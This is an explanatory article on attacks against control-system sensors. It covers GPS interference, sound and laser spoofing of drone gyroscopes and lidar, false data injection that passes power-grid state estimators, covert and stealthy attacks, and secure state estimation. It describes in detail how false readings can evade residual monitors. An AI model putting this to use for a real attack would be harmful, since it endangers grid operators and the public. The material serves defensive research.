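Interference has played a part in at least one fatal crash, though not as the main cause. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny, Russia, and failed twice to land in fog. The aircraft later lost its primary controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president has said Russian air-defence missiles were responsible. Figuet thinks the interference did not cause the crash but kept the aircraft from landing where it should have. There is weaker evidence that interference contributed to the crash of an air ambulance in New Mexico in May 2026, which killed four people. The US military was jamming GPS in the area and the crew had reported losing it, but Ryan reported in September that investigators had not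 determined a probable cause.

### Sound and light

The cheap chip-based gyroscopes used in drones each contain a tiny vibrating mass that moves sideways when the chip turns, and a circuit converts this movement into a rotation rate. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can move it in the same way. The flight controller then corrects for a rotation that is not happening and tips a level drone over.

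Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) tested whether an attacker could disable a drone with sound in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*. They tried 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers, and seven resonated at the frequencies they played, according to Discover's *Sound can knock drones out of the air*. They also tested two complete drones, and DIY Drones reports that only one went down. The researchers attached the speaker to the drone, which favoured the attacker. They estimated that a 140-decibel source could bring down a drone from about 40 metres. If 140 decibels is the level one metre from the speaker, spreading alone would reduce it to about 108 decibels at the drone. An attacker would also have to keep the sound aimed at a moving target.

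Using sound to make a gyroscope's output useless resembles jamming. Spoofing, which makes the gyroscope output a rotation the attacker has chosen, requires much finer control of the sound. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier studies that achieved both with gyroscopes, and others that spoofed accelerometers.

The Register's *Want to bring down that pesky drone?* (2017) reports that Yongdae Kim, who worked on both drone studies, showed in a 2017 talk that an attacker could also mislead some sensors with a laser pointer. Sensors that send out a signal and measure its return have a particular weakness, because they can mistake another signal for their own. Lidar, which many self-driving cars use, fires a laser pulse and calculates the distance to an object as $d = c\tau/2$, where $\tau$ is the time until the echo arrives. A pulse from another source that reaches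 the detector 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like an echo from an object 30 metres away. To produce a convincing obstacle, an attacker would need many such pulses, each timed to match the direction in which the lidar is scanning.

These false values enter before the sensor produces a number, so the defences have to start in the hardware or in how the signal is interpreted. For gyroscopes, Jeong and colleagues list shielding, altered circuits and different sampling rates, all of which require changes to the device. Their own approach is to recover the true rotation from the disturbed signal.

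## Which false measurements can no monitor detect?

An attacker who knows the monitor's model can look for false readings that agree with it. For linear plants, whether such readings exist depends on which sensors the attacker can reach, whether he can also change the commands, and whether the plant is stable.

### False readings that fit a power grid

A power grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid from meters. The state $x$ is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus (a junction where lines, generators and customers connect), and the differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) write the meter readings as

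$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $e$ is noise and the matrix $H$ depends on the grid's layout and lines. This is the measurement equation $y = Cx + v$ in power engineers' notation. The control centre calculates the estimate

$$\hat{x} = (H^{\mathsf T}WH)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}Wz,$$

in which $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the length of the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$, exceeds a threshold.

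Now suppose an attacker picks any list of errors $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$(H^{\mathsf T}WH)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The estimate has shifted by exactly $c$, but the residual has not changed. If the unaltered readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, whatever the size of $c$ or the threshold. The simplest case is three thermometers that all read three degrees low, where $H$ is a column of ones and $c = -3$.

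In a slightly larger example, two power lines supply a town. One meter measures the flow $x_1$ on the first line, another measures $x_2$ on the second, and a third measures the total, so the rows of $H$ are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If the flows are 3 and 5 megawatts and there is no noise, the meters read 3, 5 and 8. An attacker who wants the first flow to look one megawatt higher chooses $c = (1,0)$, which gives $a = (1,0,1)$. The meters now read 4, 5 and 9, which is what the meters would read without an attack if the flows were 4 and 5.

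If he changes only the first meter, the readings are 4, 5 and 8, and no pair of flows fits them. With equal weights, the estimate is $(3\tfrac{2}{3}, 4\tfrac{2}{3})$ and the residual is $(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. The monitor can detect this attack, but the residual's three entries are equal in size, so they do not show which meter is false.

To stay hidden, the attacker needs $Hc$ to be zero at every meter he cannot reach. With $m$ meters, $n$ state variables and $k$ compromised meters, this gives $m-k$ equations in $n$ unknowns, which always have a non-zero solution if $m-k$ is less than $n$. So compromising any $m-n+1$ meters is enough, or any two of the three in the example. But if the operator protects $n$ meters whose rows of $H$ are linearly independent, the only solution is $c = 0$ and no attack of this kind is possible.

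Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of five standard grids. The largest has 300 buses, 299 state variables and 1,122 meters, so the formula guarantees success only if the attacker controls at least 824 meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer, because each angle affects only nearby readings. In all five grids, four meters were enough to shift some part of the estimate. For example, the angle of a bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings: the power injected at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow measured at each end of the line.

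Targeting a particular variable takes more meters. In the 300-bus grid, ten meters were enough to target at least half of the variables, and fewer than 40 were enough for any single variable, even when the attacker left all the other estimates unchanged. Targeting ten variables at once took between 55 and 140 meters. An attacker who controls a random selection of meters does much worse. With 30 per cent of the meters, such an attacker had about a 60 per cent chance of finding any hidden attack on the 300-bus grid, and about a 10 per cent chance on a 118-bus grid.

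These results use the DC power flow model, a linear approximation of the grid, and assume that the attacker knows $H$. The longer journal version, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), cautions that the approximation becomes inaccurate for large grids, so the attacks may have less effect there. Maintenance and equipment failures also change $H$ frequently, many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice something odd. But the attacker does not need a perfect fit, because the alarm threshold has to tolerate ordinary meter errors. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that use up this tolerance to do more damage.

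### Readings that also have to fit over time

The grid's test checks each set of readings separately. A monitor that also checks how readings relate over time is harder to deceive. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) explains that grid operators long did without such monitors partly because communication links were slow and accurate models of the grid's dynamics were hard to obtain. Newer sensors and faster links have reduced both problems.

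In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) give a definition of an undetectable attack that does not depend on any particular test. Let $y(x_0, u, t)$ be the readings at time $t$ when the plant starts in state $x_0$ and the attacker injects the signal $u$. The attack is undetectable if there are two initial states $x_1$ and $x_2$ for which

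$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{at every time } t.$$

An undetectable attack produces the same readings as a run without an attack that started from a different initial state. Because the plant is linear, subtracting one run from the other leaves a run in which the attacker's signal is active and the state may move, but every reading is zero. Engineers call such motions the plant's zero dynamics. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the zero dynamics.

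For an attacker who alters only sensors, the hidden motion must satisfy

$$x[k+1] = A\,x[k], \qquad 0 = C\,x[k] + a[k].$$

Suppose the one-temperature room, which keeps 95 per cent of its warmth from one step to the next, starts at 23 degrees instead of 20. With no extra heating, the excess shrinks from 3 degrees to 2.85, then 2.71, and so on. If the thermometer's error is −3, then −2.85, then −2.71, it always cancels the excess. The readings are then the same as those from an accurate thermometer in a room that starts at 20 degrees. A monitor that has only the readings and commands cannot distinguish the two cases. It would need to know the starting temperature from another source.

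A constant error of three degrees does not follow this pattern, so it left a small residual in the Kalman filter. The undetectable error leaves no residual, but it becomes nearly harmless as it shrinks to 0.3 degrees after 45 steps.

Uncompromised sensors restrict the attacker further, since the hidden motion must produce zero readings on them too. On a 14-bus test grid, four false meters are enough to evade a monitor that checks one instant at a time. But if the operator protects one sensor that measures a single angle exactly, Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor using the grid's dynamics can detect any attack on the other meters, even if all of them are false. This works because the history of that one angle determines the whole state. The result assumes a noise-free model whose parameters the operator knows, so a real grid would offer less protection.

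An attacker who can also act on the plant has more options. In one example, a monitor measures the angle and speed of one generator in a three-generator grid. By manipulating two loads, an attacker makes the other two generators unstable while the monitored one continues to run normally. In another example, a thief takes water from a reservoir, falsifies one pressure sensor and adjusts a pump to restore the pressure elsewhere, and none of the network's seven sensors reveals the theft.

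### When the error can grow without limit

The hidden error in the room fades because the room is stable, meaning that any excess warmth leaks away. In an unstable plant, a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. In a chemical reactor that produces more heat as it gets hotter, for example, any deviation from the operating temperature might grow by 5 per cent a step. An undetectable error has to grow at the same rate. If the thermometer starts 0.1 degrees low, it is about 13 degrees low after 100 steps, and the reactor is about 13 degrees hotter than the controller's estimate. The residual of a filter with a gain of 0.2 is 0.1 degrees at the first step and shrinks by 15 per cent at each later step.

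The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli found the condition for this kind of attack. A mode is a pattern of deviation $v$ that is multiplied by a fixed factor $\lambda$ at each step, so that $Av = \lambda v$. It is unstable if $|\lambda| > 1$. If the attacker controls every sensor on which an unstable mode appears, he can add $-\varepsilon\lambda^k Cv$ to the readings for some tiny $\varepsilon$. The mode then grows in the plant without appearing in the readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe this as making the unstable mode unobservable.

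The filter's own equations show why a stable plant is safe from unlimited error. The error in the estimate, $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$, changes according to

$$\epsilon[k+1] = A\,\epsilon[k] - K\,r[k] + w[k].$$

If the attacker keeps the residual $r$ below a threshold and the disturbances $w$ are bounded, each step adds only a bounded amount. In a stable plant, earlier contributions shrink fast enough that the total also stays bounded.

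A mode that neither grows nor fades is a borderline case. Nothing pulls a ship back to its course after it drifts sideways, so a spoofer can keep the residual small and constant while the error in the ship's estimated position grows steadily. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) includes plants with such modes in its proof that the error can grow without limit if an attacker controls all the sensors. The paper suggests stabilizing an unstable plant with a second controller, located at the plant, that doesn't use the vulnerable network.

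### Covert attacks

An attacker who can change both the commands and the readings can make a stable plant drift too. He first adds a signal $a_u$ to the commands. He then uses a model of the plant, $G$, to calculate the effect $Ga_u$ that this will have on the readings, and subtracts it before they reach the monitor:

$$\tilde{y} = y - G\,a_u.$$

Control engineers call this a covert attack. The attacker might add enough heat to warm the room by 0.15 degrees a step. The total rise would be 0.15 degrees, then 0.29, then 0.43, and would eventually approach 3 degrees as heat loss grows to match the added heat. If he subtracts the total rise from each reading, the controller and the monitor receive exactly what they would have received without the attack. Ten times as much heat would warm the room by 30 degrees and be no easier to detect, as long as the heater could supply it.

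A better statistical test cannot help, because the readings contain no information about the attack. Anand and colleagues note that the damage has no limit when the attacker knows the plant perfectly. An independent thermometer that the attacker cannot reach would reveal the attack, as would a large enough difference between the plant and the attacker's model of it. A controller that falsifies its own sensor readings is well placed to carry out a covert attack, since it already issues the commands.

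### How much harm fits below a threshold?

Most attacks leave some trace. An attack is stealthy if its trace stays below the monitor's alarm threshold, so stealthiness depends on the test. For example, a cumulative sum test can expose an attack that is stealthy under a chi-square test, but neither test can expose an undetectable attack, because it leaves no trace.

To measure the damage a stealthy attacker can do, Anand and colleagues define an impact metric,

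$$I = \sup_a J(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_D(r) \le \tau.$$

Here $J$ is the harm from the false signal $a$ (such as the error in the estimate), $f_D(r)$ is the number the detector calculates from the residual, and $\tau$ is the detector's alarm threshold. The metric is the greatest harm that any attack can do without triggering an alarm.

The one-temperature room is simple enough to solve by hand. Without noise, the error equation becomes $\epsilon[k+1] = \alpha\,\epsilon[k] - K\,r[k]$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of its warmth that the room retains. The attacker does best by holding the residual at the threshold, which gives a maximum error of

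$$I = \frac{K\tau}{1-\alpha}.$$

The table uses a filter gain of 0.2 and a threshold of one degree.

| Fraction of a deviation retained per step, $\alpha$ | Largest error in the estimate without an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 degrees |
| 0.9 | 2 degrees |
| 0.95 | 4 degrees |
| 0.98 | 10 degrees |
| 0.99 | 20 degrees |
| 1 | No limit; grows by 0.2 degrees a step |
| 1.05 | No limit; grows by a constant percentage in the long run |

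The same alarm therefore protects a draughty room much better than a well-insulated one. Halving the threshold or the filter gain would halve the possible harm in the first five rows. But a lower threshold causes more false alarms, and a lower gain makes the filter slower to correct genuine errors. At a gain of zero, the attack would be harmless only because the filter would no longer use the sensor.

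Stafström and colleagues calculate the largest error possible at any moment when disturbances are limited in size and an attacker controls every sensor. In one example, a stable plant with two state variables and a Kalman filter, the limit on the error is 1.22 in normal operation. Under attack it rises to 19.37 if the threshold is just high enough to rule out false alarms. About 14.4 of this comes from the false residual. The other 5.0 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the filter can no longer correct because it receives no genuine measurements. Even with a threshold near zero, the limit would therefore be about four times its normal value.

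They then add a safety filter, which overrides commands when the estimated state gets too close to a forbidden region. With a safety margin based on the normal limit of 1.22, a simulated attack moves the estimate away from the boundary, so the safety filter does not intervene and the plant enters the forbidden region. A margin based on 19.37 prevents this, but it also restricts the plant when nobody is attacking it. A different filter gain brings the two limits closer together but usually raises the normal one. Lowering the threshold can have a smaller drawback. In simulations of 1,000 random plants, cutting it by a quarter often caused few additional false alarms.

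Harm can also occur where nobody measures it. Anand and colleagues give the example of seven connected water tanks in which the operator measures the level in the first but cares about the level in the sixth. A varying false command to the pumps causes a significant error in the sixth tank while keeping the residual at the first below the alarm threshold. When a plant's zero dynamics are unstable, a hidden motion grows by itself and the greatest possible ratio of harm to residual is infinite. Researchers can obtain a finite ratio by assuming that the attacker has limited energy or must return the plant to normal afterwards, but these assumptions do not make the plant any safer.

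A resource metric instead measures how much an attacker needs to control, usually as the smallest number of sensors or actuators he must compromise to hide an attack on a chosen one. The four meters in the grid simulations are an example. Anand and colleagues analyze another model of the 14-bus grid, in which the operator measures six voltage angles. For an attack on each generator, they report how many additional actuators the attacker would need to keep the residual at zero. He would need two for generator 2 and six for generator 5, so they rate the attack on generator 2 as more likely.

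The number of components an attacker must compromise is a rough guide to how likely an attack is, since six devices with the same default password may be easier to compromise than two in a guarded building. The number can also change abruptly when part of a grid disconnects, and calculating it exactly for a large system is computationally hard. It is more useful for comparing weak points in the same plant than for predicting attacks.

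### Limits that apply to every test

An operator might hope that a cleverer test would find the trace that a simple threshold misses. The Kullback-Leibler divergence limits how much any test can achieve. If $p$ is the probability distribution of the residuals in normal operation and $q$ is their distribution under attack, the divergence is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(r)\,\log\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}\,dr.$$

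The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ of the residuals' distribution under attack from their normal distribution is the average evidence for the attack that the residuals provide. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. By Pinsker's inequality, a test's chance of detecting the attack can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.

For a Kalman filter with one sensor and Gaussian noise, an attack that the attacker has fixed in advance shifts the average residual at step $k$ by some amount $\bar{r}[k]$, and the divergence is

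$$D = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_k \bar{r}[k]^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residual. Let $\sigma$ be one degree. In the unstable reactor, the shift starts at 0.1 degrees and shrinks by 15 per cent a step, so $D$ never exceeds 0.018. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect this attack less than 15 per cent of the time, however long it ran and however hot the reactor became. In the heated room, a thermometer that reads three degrees low shifts the residual by 0.6 degrees indefinitely. That adds 0.18 to $D$ at every step, or 18 after 100 steps, and a test designed for this particular error would almost certainly detect it by then.

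*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) uses the average log-likelihood ratio, which is this same divergence, to design attacks in continuous time. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{S} - \lambda\,\mathcal{D} + \text{the cost of interfering with the plant},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the evidence he leaves, $\mathcal{D}$ is the damage he does, and $\lambda$ is how much he values damage compared with staying hidden. Zhou and Hu derive the best attack both for an attacker who must fix his signals in advance and for one who can adjust his interference with the plant as readings arrive. They prove that the equations have a solution over a limited period, and the period they can guarantee may shrink as $\lambda$ increases.

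Their work also shows that the choice of test matters. As the intervals get shorter, a chi-square test on changes in the residual signal comes to measure only the size of the noise, which these attacks do not change. A likelihood test instead adds up the small, persistent shifts that the attacks cause.

Zhou and Hu conclude that an attack on the sensors alone is always detectable. Their result differs from the example of the room that starts at 23 degrees because their monitor has more information about the initial state. Pasqualetti and colleagues allow any initial state, so a false reading can pass as an unexpected starting temperature. Zhou and Hu's monitor is given the probabilities of the possible initial states, so the same false reading shifts the residual. But they call an attack detectable if it leaves any statistical trace, so the reactor attack counts as detectable even though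 a monitor would probably miss it.

### Does the attacker really know the model?

Many of these results assume that attackers know more than most real attackers probably do. Even grid operators have to keep updating their models. But an attacker can still learn a good deal. Liu and colleagues point to a commercial database that maps every major substation and high-voltage line in North America, satellite photographs, and employees who might be tricked into giving information away.

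An attacker's model can also be useful when it is somewhat wrong. Suppose a room keeps 94 per cent of its warmth per step and the operator's filter uses the right figure, but the attacker believes it is 95 per cent. He carries out the covert attack described above, adding heat and subtracting what he thinks its effect will be. The controller keeps the panel at 20 degrees, the room settles at 23, and the residual settles at about −0.12 degrees. If he had made the thermometer read three degrees low without adding heat, the residual would have been about −0.69, so his imperfect model removes more than four fifths of it. The remaining residual grows in proportion to the attack, so his error limits how large an attack he can hide, whereas an attacker with a perfect model has no such limit.

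Anand and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge as a benchmark. If a plant can withstand an attacker who knows everything, it can also withstand one with the same access who knows less, so the operator does not have to guess what a particular attacker knows. But designing for such an attacker may lead to expensive protection or wide safety margins against attacks that nobody could carry out.

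Probabilistic risk metrics offer a compromise. They assign probabilities to the possible models of the plant, then calculate the harm for each. Suppose a designer must choose an alarm threshold before anyone has measured how well a room holds its heat. She gives the values 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. With the threshold and filter gain in the table, the greatest hidden errors are 2, 4, 10 and 20 degrees, and she can summarise them in several ways:

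| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average over all four cases | 4.7 degrees |
| Value at risk | Level that the harm will not exceed with 80 per cent probability | 4 degrees |
| Conditional value at risk | Average over the worst 20 per cent of cases | 12.5 degrees |
| Worst case | Greatest harm in any case | 20 degrees |

The value at risk would still be 4 degrees if the worst room allowed an error of 200 degrees instead of 20, so a designer who worries about rare disasters would do better with one of the last two measures. All four measures assume that the attacker discovers which room he is in and chooses the most harmful stealthy attack, so the probabilities describe only the building.

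Anand and colleagues also consider an attacker who does not know which model is correct. If the operator does know, the attacker has to find a signal that stays below the threshold for every model he considers possible, which restricts him severely. The task is easier when the operator is also uncertain, because the operator may attribute the residual to an error in his own model.

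## How many false sensors can an estimator tolerate?

An attacker who can alter every relevant sensor can hide the plant's true state completely, but the operator has a better chance if the attacker can reach only some of the sensors. In secure state estimation, an estimator receives readings from $p$ sensors, up to $q$ of which may report anything, and has to recover the true state without knowing which ones are false. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows when this is possible for a linear plant.

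The model is the measurement equation without noise, $y[k] = Cx[k] + a[k]$, where only the false sensors have non-zero entries in $a$. The false values can be of any size and follow any pattern. The set of false sensors stays the same, because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state, and an attacker has little reason to give up a sensor he already controls. The equations omit the commands because the estimator knows them and can subtract their effect.

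Without a limit on the number of false sensors, an estimator cannot recover the system's state. Over $T$ steps it receives $pT$ readings from $p$ sensors, but it has $n + pT$ unknowns: the $n$ entries of the initial state and a possible error in every reading. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparsity in control problems* that more sensors or a longer record would not help, because each new reading brings a new possible error. The estimator can recover the state only by assuming that most sensors have no error.

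### Two explanations for the same readings

Fawzi and colleagues call $q$ attacks correctable after $T$ steps if some procedure recovers the initial state whatever that state is, whichever $q$ sensors are false and whatever they report. To state their condition, let $z$ be the difference between two possible initial states, and count the sensors whose readings it would change at least once during the $T$ steps:

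$$N(z) = \left|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\right|.$$

Here $\mathrm{supp}$ means the set of non-zero entries. The attacks are correctable exactly when $N(z) > 2q$ for every $z$ other than zero.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some difference $z$ changes at most $2q$ sensors. Split these sensors into two groups of at most $q$ each. Let the first group give the readings that would follow from the initial state $z$, and let all the other sensors read zero. Either the plant started in state $z$ and the second group is false, or it started at zero and the first group is false. Each explanation requires at most $q$ false sensors, so no procedure can tell which is right.

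The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two different initial states both explain the readings, each with at most $q$ false sensors. Any sensor that is accurate in both explanations must give the same readings for both states, so the difference between the states can change the readings only of sensors that are false in at least one explanation. There are at most $2q$ of those. If every difference between states changes the readings of more than $2q$ sensors, two such explanations cannot exist.

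Equivalently, the plant must remain observable after any $2q$ of its sensors are removed. Any difference between two initial states must therefore affect more than $2q$ of the $p$ sensors, so $q$ must be less than $p/2$, consistent with the median's breakdown point. Taking more measurements helps only for the first $n$ steps, because a sensor that has not responded to a difference by then never will.

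### Detecting takes less redundancy than correcting

An estimator can detect an attack on up to $q$ sensors, without necessarily finding the true state, if any two different initial states produce different readings on more than $q$ sensors. An undetectable attack must imitate a run from another initial state, so the readings from the two initial states can differ only on the false sensors. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses this weaker condition to detect attacks on encrypted readings without the secret key.

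Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, use the theory of error-correcting codes to derive how many false sensors an estimator can detect and how many it can correct. They treat each sensor's whole record as one symbol in a message. Let $\theta$ be the smallest number such that any $\theta$ of the $p$ sensors are enough to determine the state. Two different initial states can share at most $\theta - 1$ records, so their messages differ in at least $p - \theta + 1$ places. An estimator can therefore detect up to $p - \theta$ false sensors and correct any number below $(p-\theta+1)/2$. With five sensors and $\theta = 2$, for example, it can detect three but correct only one. If two are false, the readings might fit one initial state with sensors 4 and 5 false, and another with sensors 2 and 3 false.

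The number of sensors alone therefore says little about tolerance. Each plant in this table has three:

| Plant | Fewest sensors that any difference changes | False sensors it can correct | False sensors it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room with three thermometers | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two power lines, with a meter on each and one on the total | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three separate rooms with one thermometer each | 1 | 0 | 0 |

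In the first plant, correction amounts to majority voting. Two false thermometers that agree can outvote the accurate one, but their disagreement with it still reveals a problem. In the second plant, one extra megawatt on the first line changes both that line's meter reading and the total, which is why a single false meter in the town's supply left a residual that did not show which meter was false.

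In the third plant, no heat flows between the rooms, so a temperature difference in one room changes the reading of only one thermometer. The other two thermometers give no information about that room, so an error that fades at the room's own rate is undetectable, as it was in the single heated room.

Dynamics can make up for a lack of duplicate sensors. Suppose three loaded carts circle a track with three scales, and each cart moves to the next scale at every step. At the first step, each scale weighs a different cart, so the estimator cannot correct any false scales. After three steps, every scale has weighed every cart, and the estimator can correct one false scale. This is a small version of an example from Fawzi and colleagues. They also prove that almost every choice of $A$ and $C$ reaches the maximum tolerance, the largest whole number below $p/2$, within $n$ steps.

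Real plants can be exceptions to "almost every" because engineers do not choose plants at random. Suppose the three rooms are identical and exchange heat equally. If the second room is one degree too warm and the third is one degree too cool, their effects on the first room cancel at every step. Only two thermometers respond, so the estimator can detect one false sensor but cannot correct it. Small differences between the rooms would break the symmetry, but the first thermometer's response would be so weak that noise could hide it.

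A controller can sometimes increase the tolerance by changing how the plant behaves. Fawzi and colleagues show that if a command can steer the whole state, a suitable feedback law reaches the maximum tolerance and leaves the designer almost free to choose how fast each deviation fades. This feedback law needs the true state, so they have in mind a local controller with secure wiring that makes the plant easier for a remote supervisor to monitor over vulnerable communication links.

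### Searching for the false sensors

The most direct estimator searches for the smallest set of sensors it can discard so that the remaining readings are consistent with a single state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any method can correct $q$ false sensors, this one can. But the number of sets to check grows very quickly with the number of sensors. With 20 sensors and up to nine false, there are about 430,000 sets. With 60 sensors and up to 20 false, there are about 8 quadrillion, and a computer that checked a million a second would need almost 250 years.

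It can also be hard to work out how many false sensors a plant tolerates. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) proves that checking whether a plant stays observable after the loss of any $r$ sensors is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every plant. The problem is much easier when every mode grows or fades at a different rate, because an engineer then only has to check that each of the $n$ modes appears on more than $2q$ sensors. Two modes of the three identical rooms fade at the same rate, so this simpler check doesn't apply to them.

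A common shortcut is to pick the state that minimizes the total size of the sensors' errors, instead of the number of false sensors. Standard software can solve this convex problem quickly. The idea comes from compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering signals with few non-zero entries. When all the sensors measure one temperature on the same scale, this estimate is the median of their readings.

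The shortcut can fail where the full search succeeds. Suppose three sensors respond to a one-degree rise by 1, 1 and 3 units. The true rise is zero, but the third sensor reads 3 units while the others read 0. A rise of zero would mean that one sensor is false, and a rise of one degree would mean that two are, so the search correctly chooses zero. But the total error is 3 units for a rise of zero and only 2 for a rise of one degree, so the shortcut chooses one degree. The shortcut is guaranteed to work only if, for every difference, the total response of any $q$ sensors is smaller than the total response of the others. Rescaling the third sensor would solve the problem here, but a plant with several quantities may have no scale that works for every difference.

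Fawzi and colleagues tested the shortcut on a random plant with 20 sensors, using false values about 20 times as large as the state. It recovered the state in all 200 trials with up to five false sensors, whereas the theoretical limit for almost any such plant is nine. On a model of the 14-bus power grid with 35 sensors, the shortcut always succeeded with up to four false sensors, and more than 90 per cent of the time with up to 12.

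In these results, the attacked sensors were chosen at random, and the researchers excluded the one sensor that measured a generator's angle. Without that sensor the grid is unobservable, because shifting every angle equally changes no other reading. An attacker who could choose a target would need to corrupt only that one, so the grid's guaranteed tolerance is zero even though it has 35 sensors.

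*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) returns to the full search but uses each failed guess to rule out others. One program, a satisfiability solver, proposes a set of false sensors that obeys all the rules found so far. A second program checks whether the remaining sensors' readings are consistent with a single state. If they aren't, it looks for a small group of sensors whose readings conflict and adds the rule that at least one of them is false. For instance, if sensors 1, 4 and 7 cannot all be accurate, every set the solver proposes from then on includes at least one of them.

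In simulations, using small conflicting groups reduced the number of guesses by a factor of 50 on average compared with rejecting one set at a time. Adding a test that clears a group of agreeing sensors raised the factor to 75, but the test is safe only if the plant stays observable after any $3q$ sensors are removed. The convex shortcut gave wrong answers in several of the researchers' comparisons. Their method avoids such errors when there is no noise, but it may need far more guesses in the worst case. For 60 sensors with up to 20 false, the proven upper limit using conflicting groups is still about 8 quadrillion guesses.

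### What noise changes

With noise, even accurate thermometers disagree slightly, so an estimator cannot simply look for readings that match. Mishra and colleagues instead run a Kalman filter on every possible set of $p-q$ sensors. For each set $s$, they check whether the residuals are as small as noise alone would make them over a long period. When the state is a single quantity and each sensor measures it directly, every sensor in the set must satisfy

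$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} r[k]^2 \;\le\; P_s + \sigma^2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $P_s$ is the filter's normal mean squared error, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the sensor noise, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for chance.

A set that passes may still contain a false sensor, but it must also contain an accurate one because $p-q$ is greater than $q$. The accurate sensor's residual is the estimate's error plus that sensor's noise. If this residual is small on average, the estimate must be close to the truth, even if the estimator hasn't identified every false sensor.

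Suppose the temperature changes by random steps with a variance of 1, and each of three thermometers has noise with the same variance. A Kalman filter that uses three accurate thermometers predicts the next temperature with a mean squared error of about 1.26. With two, the error is about 1.37. If one of the three thermometers is false, an estimator can still keep the error over a long enough period to about 1.37, plus a small allowance, with a small chance of failure. No estimator can guarantee a lower error, because an attacker could make one thermometer report only zeros, which would leave two useful sensors.

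Mishra and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the plant and the noise statistics but cannot predict future noise. Their guarantee covers only the average error over many steps, so the error can be large for a short time, which could be enough to damage a fast plant. The method also needs one filter for each set, so the amount of computation is again a problem.

Shoukry and colleagues consider noise of limited size instead. A false signal can then go undetected within the noise, but it can shift the estimate by at most a fixed multiple of the noise level (apart from the solver's numerical tolerance). The multiple is large if the sensors that remain after removing the false ones barely determine the state. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a class of nonlinear plants with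 irregularly timed readings, and its error limit also does not depend on the attack.

### Can a controller manage without the true state?

Fawzi and colleagues show that regulating a plant is, in one important sense, no easier than working out its exact state. If a controller can bring the plant to rest quickly enough despite any $q$ false sensors, then those $q$ attacks must be correctable. Conversely, a controller that can recover the state can regulate the plant by applying an ordinary feedback law to the recovered state.

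The proof again uses two explanations for the same readings. If the attacks are not correctable, some initial state $\bar{x}$ can produce the same readings as an initial state of zero, so the controller must issue the same commands in both cases. When the plant starts at zero, a controller that meets the requirement has to keep it there, so its commands have no effect on the state. They also have no effect when the plant starts at $\bar{x}$, so the deviation fades only as fast as it would without a controller. This contradicts the assumption that the controller brings the plant to rest faster than that.

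"Quickly enough" here means faster than all of the plant's own modes. The result is false without this requirement. For example, the three separate rooms return to their resting temperatures with the heating off, however many thermometers are false, although an estimator cannot correct even one false thermometer. If the plant is stable, a designer who needs only slow, safe behaviour may therefore manage with fewer sensors than the theorem suggests.

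An approximate estimate of the state may also not be enough to keep a plant safe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines whether a safety system around a learned controller still works when sensors are false, and finds that the safety guarantee can fail suddenly as the estimate gradually becomes less accurate. For example, if a safety filter has a margin of one degree, its guarantee holds when the estimation error is 0.9 degrees but not when it is 1.1 degrees.

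### Why the Byzantine generals need more than three

A similar result in computer science requires more redundancy. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described generals who must agree on a plan by exchanging messages, although some of them are traitors. All loyal generals must follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his. Without signed messages, tolerating up to $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ generals. Three generals therefore cannot tolerate a single traitor, although one false thermometer among three is tolerable.

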